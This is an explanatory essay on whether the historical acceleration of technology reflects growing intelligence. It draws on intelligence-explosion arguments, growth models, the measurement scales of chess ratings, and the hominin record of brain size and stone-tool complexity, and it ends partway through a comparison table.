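# Whether Accelerating Technology Is Evidence of Growing Intelligence

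## Two explanations of accelerating technology

Technological acceleration is an increase in the rate of technological progress, whatever the cause. Technology changes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and it changed faster then than it did 5,000 years ago. The cause is less clear. One explanation is that the minds behind technology grew more intelligent. The other is that minds stayed much the same, but there were more of them, with better tools and more knowledge. Both may be true, perhaps in different periods.

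The answer matters for a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have expected an intelligence explosion, in which more intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones and intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level. Some writers treat the long acceleration of technology as a sign that such an explosion is coming. Others are reassured by the same history, because technology has long helped to improve technology and no such explosion has followed.

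### Good's argument

The forecast goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later authors tend to leave out that condition when they quote him.

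B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), spelled out the steps. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are, and so better at designing machines. Since people could design that machine, the machine, as a better designer, can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each machine after that. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

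But "ever more intelligent" is a weaker conclusion than "far more intelligent". If the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the one before, intelligence rises forever but never gains more than 20 points. Whether the gains add up to far more intelligence depends on how much extra designing ability a given gain in intelligence produces. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) compared this return to the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile, which is roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if the factor is below one and grows if it is above one, at a pace that depends on how long each round takes. Enrico Fermi's first pile, in 1942, had a factor of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it relied on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If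 the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same factor on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Nobody knows the corresponding number for minds. Yudkowsky set out the case for both an explosion and a fizzle, in which self-improving machines level off because the easy improvements run out quickly and each further gain takes many times as much effort as the last. Good's argument has no premise about the past, so the history of technology can't refute it directly or substitute for the missing number.

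### Technology that improves technology

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known statement of the rival account in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that the more capable methods from one stage of progress are used to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner. Sandberg's 2009 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a further loop in Kurzweil's law, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Kurzweil expects machine superintelligence to join the process in time, but both loops can run without it, even if human brains do not change from one generation to the next.

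*When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) quotes the writer Ramez Naam on the example of the chip maker Intel. Large teams of Intel engineers design processors using computers that contain earlier Intel chips. Faster chips allow more detailed simulations and let the design software do more of the work, which helps the engineers design faster chips. Naam argues that this feedback loop changed people's lives enormously without any sudden take-off.

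Economists have modeled such loops mathematically. In one family of growth models that Sandberg reviewed, the output of new ideas depends on the number of researchers, the capital they use and the technology they already have. These models have no variable for intelligence, yet growth becomes explosive, even with a fixed population, if capital and existing technology together feed back strongly enough.

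Yudkowsky, who believes an intelligence explosion is possible, is emphatic that human brains with essentially the same architecture produced all the technological progress in known history. He mentions theories that humans have continued to evolve over the last ten thousand years, but thinks the proposed changes are far too small to have altered the basic design of a brain of about 1,250 cubic centimetres. His claim does not cover earlier prehistory, when brains did grow.

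Writers have often conflated the two accounts under the word "singularity", for which Sandberg counted nine meanings. An older essay, Yudkowsky (2007), distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school holds that technological change speeds up because it builds on itself; its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so one can predict when inventions will arrive. The Event Horizon school, advocated mainly by the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than new gadgets could; its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything after such minds appear. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that using technology to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop, since intelligence produces technology; its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than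 one further improvement of similar size.

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes smooth progress through a period when the Event Horizon school says prediction is impossible and the Intelligence Explosion school expects progress to rise above the curve. So evidence that technology accelerates along a regular curve favours one school's strong claim and gives little support to the other two.

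Technology can accelerate without any growth in intelligence if each invention makes the next one easier. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school starts from the premise that intelligence has always been the source of technology. That premise may well be true, but it does not imply that intelligence grew.

### Kinds of growth

Much of the argument is about the shapes of curves, so exact definitions matter. A growth rate is the change in a quantity per unit of time, divided by its current size. Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls. Under exponential growth, the growth rate is constant. Under superexponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. The four columns below all start at 100 and gain 10 in the first year.

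| Year | Linear (+10 a year) | Exponential (+10% a year) | Superexponential (+10%, +20%, +30% and so on) | Hyperbolic (1,100 divided by 11 minus the year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 | 122 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 | 183 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 6,704 | 1,100 |
| 11 | 210 | 285 | 14,079 | no finite value |

The hyperbola stays below the other superexponential column for more than ten years and passes it only in the last weeks before year 11. In the early rows, the hyperbola is hard to distinguish from the exponential. Historical data are usually much rougher than this table, which is one reason people can disagree about the shape of the same record.

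The pattern of 10%, 20% and 30% comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by the philosopher Ord (2026), who used it against the common inference that anything with a rising growth rate must reach infinity at a finite date. Economists often write the speed of progress as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the level of technology or capability, k is a constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1 (the hyperbola in the table has r = 2). Within this family, all superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. But if dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate rises without limit and A is still finite at every date.

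Ord's other correction is that each round of a feedback loop physically takes time, whether the round is a chip generation or the training of a new AI model. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and finitely many finite improvements never add up to infinity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time can shrink towards zero. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite anyway, and a hyperbolic model can still describe a stretch of history well, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a population that will later run out of food.

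All these definitions assume a quantity for which percentages make sense, such as the number of people or tonnes of steel. It is much less clear that percentages make sense for intelligence scores. Hutter (2012) showed in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a change of scale can even make bounded progress look explosive.

### What can speed up discovery

At least six things can raise the pace of discovery:

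- more minds, although twice as many inventors may produce less than twice as much if they duplicate one another's work
- faster minds, which do the same thinking in less time
- more able minds, which have ideas that others would not reach in any length of time
- better tools, from lenses to design software
- more stored knowledge, because most inventions extend or combine earlier ones
- better institutions, such as schools, journals and markets, which spread a solution once somebody has found it.

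Stored knowledge can also work in the opposite direction, since people tend to make the easy discoveries first.

Each of these can have large effects on its own. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computer owners could run copies of scanned human brains as workers. World output in the model doubles within months, even though, as Yudkowsky pointed out, no mind in it is smarter than the smartest living person.

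A standard equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Ord reproduces, helps show why the causes are hard to separate. It gives the speed of progress as dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is productivity per researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way, and β captures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is 1, doubling L and doubling δ raise the speed of progress by the same factor, so a record of A alone isn't enough to tell which happened. If λ is ½, quadrupling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling δ.

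Population is therefore a confound, a second possible cause that changes along with the one being studied. Counting researchers removes it, but δ still includes other confounds, because a better microscope raises a biologist's output just as a better brain would. Research productivity is the progress made per unit of research effort, whatever the cause. Research ability is how much one mind can discover in a given time with given tools and knowledge, and it is the sense of "intelligence" that matters for growth. There is a good deal of historical evidence about research productivity, but less about research ability, because that requires cases where tools and knowledge stayed fixed, which are rare.

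### Speed, techne and intelligence

Research ability as just defined includes speed, because a mind that thinks twice as fast gets more done in a day. Whether the faster mind is also more intelligent is a separate question, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has examined most closely. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and asks what would happen if one occurred in a simulated world inhabited by copies of human minds.

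If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice only that the world outside seems to slow down, because their thoughts, conversations and experiments keep the same pace relative to one another. An outside historian with a calendar would see inventions arriving faster every year. If the power goes into adding inhabitants instead, each individual stays as limited as before, but the larger society can again invent more per year. Hutter allows that one might regard such a society as a single organism whose intelligence explodes, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he sees no clear tendency for bigger groups to make more intelligent decisions. In both cases invention accelerates even though no individual has become more intelligent.

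The third possibility is to speed up the inhabitants but not their surroundings. They then have more time to think between events and should make better decisions, up to a limit set by how much new information they receive. Hutter concedes that it is not easy to clearly separate speed from intelligence in this case.

Chalmers took a firmer position and called the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent, though he thought they would reinforce each other. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes a similar argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. The argument is less persuasive for a mind that starts at the human level, because speed alone might give it a large advantage. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through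 the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours.

The distinction also applies to recent models of AI progress, several of which, according to Ord, do not represent intelligence at all. In these models, AI systems that do research about as well as a person find ways to run on less computing power, so the same computers can run ever more of them. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion.

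In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a different distinction. They use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and the Greek word "techne" for the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. An engineer with a computer and a technical library has far more techne than the same engineer on a desert island, but the same intelligence. They hold that human intelligence has changed little over historical time while human techne has improved considerably. If they are right, the long acceleration of technology is evidence of growing techne rather than growing intelligence.

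They also argue that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and that machines would therefore overtake human techne over a prolonged period rather than in a burst. This step is less secure, because Good's argument is about how fast the machine improves, and the width of the human range does not settle that. A wide range means only that a steadily improving machine takes longer to pass from the least capable people to the most capable.

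### What history could tell us about an intelligence explosion

Two questions need separate answers. Did growing intelligence cause technology to accelerate in the past? Even if it played no part, does that acceleration make a future intelligence explosion more likely?

If the answer to the historical question is yes, that would support only half of Good's loop, the claim that more able minds speed up technology. It would not show that those minds can build still more able ones. If the answer is no, the predictive question is also left open, and one argument treats the constancy of human brains as a reason to expect an explosion. Yudkowsky observed that farming, science and computers all produced compounding gains, although nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve all of these. Its growth should then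 be much faster than human progress has been, and the historical record would give something like a lower bound.

Hanson draws a more modest conclusion from the same history. He prefers the "outside view", which means judging a new case by the record of similar cases instead of reasoning about its details. For instance, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture each errand. Hanson's similar cases are the few earlier times the growth rate jumped, including the arrival of farming and of industry. On that basis he expects another jump, with no special role for smarter minds. He also distrusts theories built on quantities that nobody has measured.

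Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique, a lesson from economics. American data once showed a regular trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but the pattern shifted when the central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A trend measured under one set of conditions may not hold when those conditions change, and every trend in Hanson's record comes from a world in which human minds did the research. People also disagree about which cases are similar. Kurzweil compares the future to Moore's law and Hanson compares it to farming, while one online sceptic grouped such predictions with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

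Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. It works only if the ability of minds was among the things that held progress back. If the main constraints were slow experiments, scarce capital or small populations, better minds would add less than he supposes. The long period in which brains hardly changed does not show which is true, because it does not reveal what would happen if brains improved. Better evidence comes from cases in which ability may have changed, such as the growth of early human brains, the rise of intelligence test scores in the twentieth century and the recent improvement of AI models.

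## Chess ratings: one record that looks steady or explosive depending on the scale

To tell whether growth in ability sped up, one needs a scale that measures how fast ability was growing at each point. Computer chess is about the best case for measuring this. Programs have played people and one another for decades, every game has a definite result, and nobody doubts that later programs play better. Yet people who agree on the results still disagree about whether the improvement was linear or exponential.

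Chess federations rate players with a system devised by Arpad Elo, which predicts results using only the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is d points ahead is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. That is 64% for a lead of 100 and 76% for a lead of 200. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) puts an average club player at around 1500 and International Masters above 2400.

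### Linear ratings from exponential computing

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. On average, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while the computing power the programs used grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

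The 12% probably understates software's contribution. Hardware and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a statistical fit can easily misattribute the effect of one to the other. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a modern program on a single 1994 desktop computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion, several years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer did so with far more computing power.

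The line is straight because exponential growth in computing produces steady growth in how many turns ahead a chess program can look, and this steadily raises its Elo. The program searches through the possible moves and replies, so each extra turn multiplies the work by a constant. With ten possible moves per turn, looking four turns ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Prost describes experiments in which Ken Thompson found that one extra turn of depth added about 200 Elo points to the rating of his program Belle.

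In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used this record to argue against Good's argument in a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Felten called Elo the natural measure of chess skill and said it had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, although computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. He suggested that designing machines may be like chess in this respect. If the rate at which intelligence grows is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten thought this very plausible but admitted that nobody knows, and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

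### The same games on other scales

Ord's 2026 paper addresses the common claim that chess programs improve "only" linearly, though it does not mention Felten. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, and every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength, and Ord considers it unclear which description is better.

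Felten had already considered this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He called the exponential version "ExpElo" and agreed that it makes the same predictions as Elo and is equally good mathematically. He still preferred Elo, for reasons discussed below.

He also put the historical rate of improvement at about 50 points a year. The table follows a program that improves at that rate, starting 500 points behind an opponent that never changes. The odds are the program's expected score divided by the opponent's.

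| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −500 | 0.056 | 5% |
| 5 | −250 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | +250 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 20 | +500 | 18 | 95% |
| 25 | +750 | 75 | 98.7% |
| 30 | +1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |

The Elo column rises linearly. The odds grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.33 a year. The share of points, which in a game without draws is the probability of winning, rises faster each year for ten years, then more slowly as it approaches 100%. Someone who saw only the last column could report a breakthrough around year 10 and stagnation by year 25.

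Even the 33% a year depends on the choice of measure. If there are no draws and each game is independent of the last, the odds of winning two games in a row, as against losing two in a row, grow by 78% a year. Real chess has many draws, which create another difference between measures. Version 18 of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, can fairly be described as either 30% stronger than version 17 or four times as strong. When its developers announced version 18, they reported a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17, which by the formula above means 57% of the points, or odds of 1.3 to one. They also reported that version 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost.

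The conclusion from Felten's analogy also depends on the choice of scale. Let I be a machine's computing power, and suppose the machine's design output sets the speed at which I grows over time T. If design output behaves like an Elo rating, it rises with log I, and I grows roughly as T log T. But 242 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by about four, so the odds rise roughly as I^0.6. If design output behaves like those odds, I grows roughly as T^2.5. If it behaves like the odds of winning two games in a row, it rises roughly as I^1.2, and because the exponent is above 1, the growth is hyperbolic. We can't use the chess record to find the number missing from Good's argument until we know which measure of playing strength corresponds to an amount of design work.

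### Order, differences and ratios

Numbers can carry different amounts of information, depending on their scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. For example, the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" and percentage growth are meaningful. Growth rates therefore need a ratio scale, but an interval scale is enough to tell whether a record follows a straight line.

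Elo is at best an interval scale, so its zero is arbitrary. If a federation added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, no prediction would change, but a 50-point gain for a player at 1500 would shrink from 3.3% to 2%. Different rating lists do put the zero in different places. The three rating columns in the Computer Chess Index (2026) place Stockfish's January 2026 version between 3553 and 3665. In July, Banks posted a new list for a chess variant in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)*, with Stockfish 18 at 3827.

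Bradley–Terry strength does have a true zero, a player who always loses, and doubling it doubles the odds against every opponent. This holds only if the model is right that odds multiply along a chain, so that if A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B over C, A is a 9-to-1 favourite over C. A rise of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019 implies odds of about 670,000 to one for the last programs against the first, and nobody has played enough games to check. Elo's original system assumed that each player's performance follows a normal curve. This gives almost the same predictions as the formula above for closely matched players, but for players 1,000 points apart it implies odds of about 5,000 to one instead of 316 to one.

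The case for treating IQ points as equal intervals is weaker. Test makers rank people's results and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 because test makers defined it that way. An IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100.

AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The percentage of tasks solved has a true zero, but a model that solves none may still have some ability, and one that solves all may have much more than the test required. As a measure of ability, the percentage is ordinal, meaning it ranks models but doesn't measure the gaps between them. Indices that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimate those gaps by assuming a particular curve that links ability to scores.

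Better tests would not entirely solve this, because we would still have to infer the skill from the score, and the ability people care about from the skill. Typing speed has a true zero, so 80 words a minute is twice 40, but the faster typist isn't twice as good a writer. For intelligence, nobody has found a scale on which equal steps clearly mean equal gains. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average human, because its growth assumptions lack support. Without a ratio scale, the hypothesis in that form has no definite meaning, which is a problem for its critics as well as its defenders.

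### A bounded score that reaches infinity

Chess has a best possible level of play, since every position has at least one move that leads to the best achievable result. Felten estimated how close chess programs were to that level. Suppose a player makes one mistake in every 100 moves and a game lasts 50 moves. The player then plays about half of all games perfectly and scores 50% in those games against a perfect opponent. That gives a total score of at least 25%, which corresponds to a rating no more than about 200 points below the perfect player's. Felten used research on error rates by Ken Regan and others to estimate that perfect play would rate around 3600, and he expected ratings to level off within a few years.

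They have slowed since but have not stopped. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, gives Lc0 a rating of 3610 after 297 games, making it the association's first program above 3600. The Computer Chess Index tests all versions of Stockfish on one type of processor, so its figures reflect software alone. Stockfish gained 54 to 77 points a year between November 2016 and September 2020, depending on the column, and 25 to 42 a year from then until January 2026. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, added up to 44 more in the developers' own tests. The lists do not share a zero point, so these figures do not show exactly how much room for improvement is left.

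Hutter's example of bounded progress that looks explosive relies on the same ceiling. Suppose a program's intelligence at chess, I, rises steadily and reaches 1, which is perfect play, at time 1. On the scale 1/(1−I), the same program scores 10, 100 and 1,000 when I is 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as its play approaches perfection. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a program at I + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at I, even near the top.

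But the second scale has a practical meaning. If I is the share of moves a program gets right, 1/(1−I) is the average number of moves per mistake. Ord discusses nearly the same pair, a system's reliability and its mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. When reliability reaches 100%, the time between failures becomes infinite, which is not a paradox. Ord compares this to the infinity at a black hole's event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations, which physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

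Intelligence in general can also be measured on a bounded scale. Hutter and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure scores every agent between zero and one by averaging its expected performance over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully run. Hutter did not think this maximum necessarily rules out an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows where humans fall on the scale, and among very capable agents a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or holds power.

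### What survives a change of scale

Any increasing scale keeps the order of the systems, and with it the date at which one overtakes another. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the human record was Kasparov's 2851. Converting both numbers to Bradley–Terry strengths would not move that date. (The ratings do come from separate pools of players, which is a problem of a different kind.)

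The size of a sharp break in the trend survives as well. Suppose a score x rises at slope a just before some date and at slope b just after it, without a jump in the score itself. Let y = g(x) be any other smooth scale that rises with x. By the chain rule:

- just before the break, dy/dt = g′(x)·a, and just after it, dy/dt = g′(x)·b
- x has the same value on both sides, so g′(x) cancels and the ratio of the slopes is b/a on either scale.

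If a program's improvement suddenly doubles from 25 to 50 Elo points a year, its odds and its share of points also start rising twice as fast at that moment.

With real data, the result depends heavily on how close to the break "just before" and "just after" are. Suppose the program draws level with its opponent at the moment of the break. Averaged over five years on each side, progress after the break is 2 times as fast as before in Elo, 1.8 times in share of points and 6.3 times in odds. With one year on each side, the figure for odds falls to 2.5. The calculation therefore requires many measurements close to the break and a smooth scale. The scale itself can have a corner at the break if testers switch to a different test at the same time.

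A real break in a trend can have more than one cause. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found regular progress in the best rating on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. The jump came when a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, arrived and the testers moved to faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 points at about the same time. Other lists also recorded a large jump, even though their testers had not changed hardware, so both causes probably contributed.

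Changing the scale can remove or reverse gradual curvature. Ord gives the example of a score that rises as t^10, ever more steeply, while its logarithm rises as 10 log t, ever more slowly. Superexponential growth can also disappear. If A = e^(t²), the growth rate of A keeps rising, but log A is t², and its growth rate falls. Any smoothly rising record becomes a straight line if each score is replaced by the date on which the best system first reached it. A slow bend in a record of intelligence scores is therefore weak evidence that intelligence accelerated, unless there is independent reason to trust the scale's intervals.

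Growth to infinity at a finite date depends less on the choice of scale. If a measure A goes to infinity at some date, so does log A. Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures he calls similar, meaning that neither can grow without bound unless the other does. Reliability and time between failures are not similar, because reliability cannot exceed 100% while time between failures has no limit. Ord warns that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete, could likewise become infinite while other abilities stayed limited.

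No finite record can show that growth will reach infinity. Ord points out that whether it does depends on how the feedback behaves at every level still to come, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude it without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. When the scale is uncertain, a historical record can therefore establish only order and sharp breaks.

### Are some scales more natural than others?

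Felten responded that some scales deserve more trust than others. Chess officials adopted Elo ratings long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into 200-point classes. He saw no reason to use a different measure for machines.

This makes Elo convenient for sorting human players, but it doesn't show that 200 points represent the same amount of skill at 1200 and at 3400, where no human plays. When a reader objected that chess results can only put players in order, Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess", but replied that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a system misidentifies.

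Error rate and the value an AI system creates both have a definite meaning, but they can change in different ways. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten modelled a task on which an AI system's error rate falls exponentially and every right answer is worth more than a wrong one. People do the task until the AI becomes better at it. The value created stays flat until then, climbs steeply and soon levels off, so on a long timescale it looks like a single step, even though the error rate declines smoothly throughout.

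The objection is stronger where the outcome has physical units. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree. A degree of error is the same size for a good forecast as for a bad one, so these diminishing returns are not an artefact of a rating system. But degrees of error measure forecast accuracy, and using them to measure intelligence would require bridging the second of the two gaps described earlier, from a particular skill to general ability.

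The most natural scale for judging whether growing intelligence sped up technology would be research ability itself. It could be measured by how many ordinary researchers it would take to match what a given mind discovers in a year. That number has a true zero and meaningful ratios. But it requires some way to weigh major discoveries against minor ones, and it fails for a mind whose ideas no number of ordinary researchers would ever reach. Differences in tools and knowledge also make minds hard to compare. Chess testers can run programs from different years on the same processor, but nobody can give a Stone Age toolmaker and a modern engineer the same schooling and workshop.

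## Stone tools and brain size over three million years

The last three million years are the longest period in which biological intelligence probably did grow. Skulls from this period show roughly how large brains were, and stone tools show how hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) made things. Neither measures intelligence, but there are now enough dated finds of both to compare when brain size and toolmaking changed.

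### Brain volume

Palaeontologists estimate brain volume from the space inside a fossil skull. *Australopithecus*, an early hominin that walked upright, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, similar to a great ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 1,350 to 1,500 cubic centimetres for modern humans and for Neanderthals, close relatives who died out around 40,000 years ago.

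*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. Gingerich grouped the fossils into intervals of 100,000 years, about the limit of dating precision, and tested in which periods brain size changed in one direction more than it would by random drift. Brain size barely changed from about 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, barely changed again until 0.7 million, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago.

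The boundaries between these phases are blurred. Some stretches of significant growth in the last phase start as early as 1.1 million years ago, and some stretches of significant stasis last until 400,000 years ago. The phases also depend on the length of the intervals, much as the shape of the chess record depends on the rating scale. With intervals of 50,000 years, Gingerich could not distinguish the two growth phases from random change. A single line fitted to all the fossils shows steady growth of about 52% per million years.

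Researchers also disagree about how brains grew. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* emphasizes how often brain size stayed the same, and argues that processes within species, such as social competition, should have produced a smoother rise. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied 285 skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that brains grew within species, and grew faster in later species than in early ones. They separated this growth from differences between species, allowed for body size, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to reflect uncertain dates, body weights and family trees. Their finding may be compatible with Gingerich's phases, since slow growth in an early species is easy to mistake for none.

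### Counting the steps in a stone tool

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the start of the Oldowan, a tradition of simple flakes struck from a hand-held stone core, to about 2.9 million years ago. The Acheulean, best known for hand-axes flaked on both faces, followed about 1.76 million years ago. These labels are too coarse to show the pace of change, because each covers roughly a million years and archaeologists define them inconsistently.

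*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) counts manufacturing steps instead. It treats each way of making a tool as a recipe and uses published site reports to identify the steps. The sample had 62 recipes from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert. An earlier version of the study, in Paige's 2022 dissertation *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, lists 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone, turning the core between blows, grinding an edge and pressing off small flakes. A step counts once if there is evidence for it, however often the toolmaker repeated it.

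The study then estimated how complex a tool could get without cumulative culture, which is know-how passed on and improved over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. It used three comparisons: tools made by other primates, stones flaked by people with no experience, and experiments in which the next place to strike was chosen at random. In the dissertation's scoring, chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer and anvil use two steps. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo that make brush-tipped sticks for catching termites use six, including splitting the stick, fraying its end and trimming it to length. Random flaking can produce a core that looks carefully prepared, which scores five.

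Overall, the baseline ran from one to six steps. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that tools took two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago. From then until about 600,000 years ago they took four to seven, which overlaps with the baseline and slightly exceeds it. After that the range widened quickly to between five and 18 steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). (Scientific American counts 19 for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago.)

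Paige and Perreault read this rise as the start of reliance on cumulative culture because the recipes had become too long for an inexperienced individual to work out in a lifetime and were lengthening rapidly. Cumulative culture should produce both effects. Each generation starts from the recipes it inherits and can combine every new technique with many old ones, so a larger stock allows faster additions. Paige cites models in which this recombination makes culture grow faster than exponentially. Technology could therefore have accelerated after 600,000 years ago even if individual minds had stayed the same.

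The date depends on the test used and is based on few old sites. Paige's dissertation placed the first tools above the baseline at about 1.8 million years ago, because a recipe from that time had seven steps, one more than the chimpanzees' six. The 2024 paper applied a stricter test by dating when tools became significantly more complex than the baseline. Only 12 of the dissertation's 56 recipes are more than 770,000 years old, and a small sample is less likely to include the most complex tools of its time. When Paige reduced the number of recent sites to match, dates in the last million years still had the most support, but the 90% range for the start of rapid accumulation covered almost the whole record.

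Stone tools may also be a misleading guide to the rest of culture. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures could have accumulated improvements earlier and left no trace. Conversely, the oldest stone tools may not have required cultural transmission, though some researchers think they did. In an experiment described in Popular Archaeology's *Stone tool-making practiced by early humans may not have required cultural transmission*, all 25 participants worked out early flaking techniques without being taught. However, they were modern adults, with brains about three times as large as those of the first toolmakers. In other experiments, people learned to make good flakes much faster with a teacher, so teaching may have been useful long before it was necessary.

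### The two records side by side

The table combines Gingerich's phases with Paige and Perreault's step counts and Key's dates for some early finds.

| Years ago | Brain volume | Steps per stone tool | Early finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 2.0 million | little or no change | 2–4 | flaked stone, 3.3 million; Oldowan, 2.9 million |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | growth | 2–4, then 4–7 from 1.8 million | hand-axes, 1.76 million |
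| 1.5 to 0.7 million | little or no change | 4–7 | regular bone tools, 1.5 million; fire, by 780,000 |
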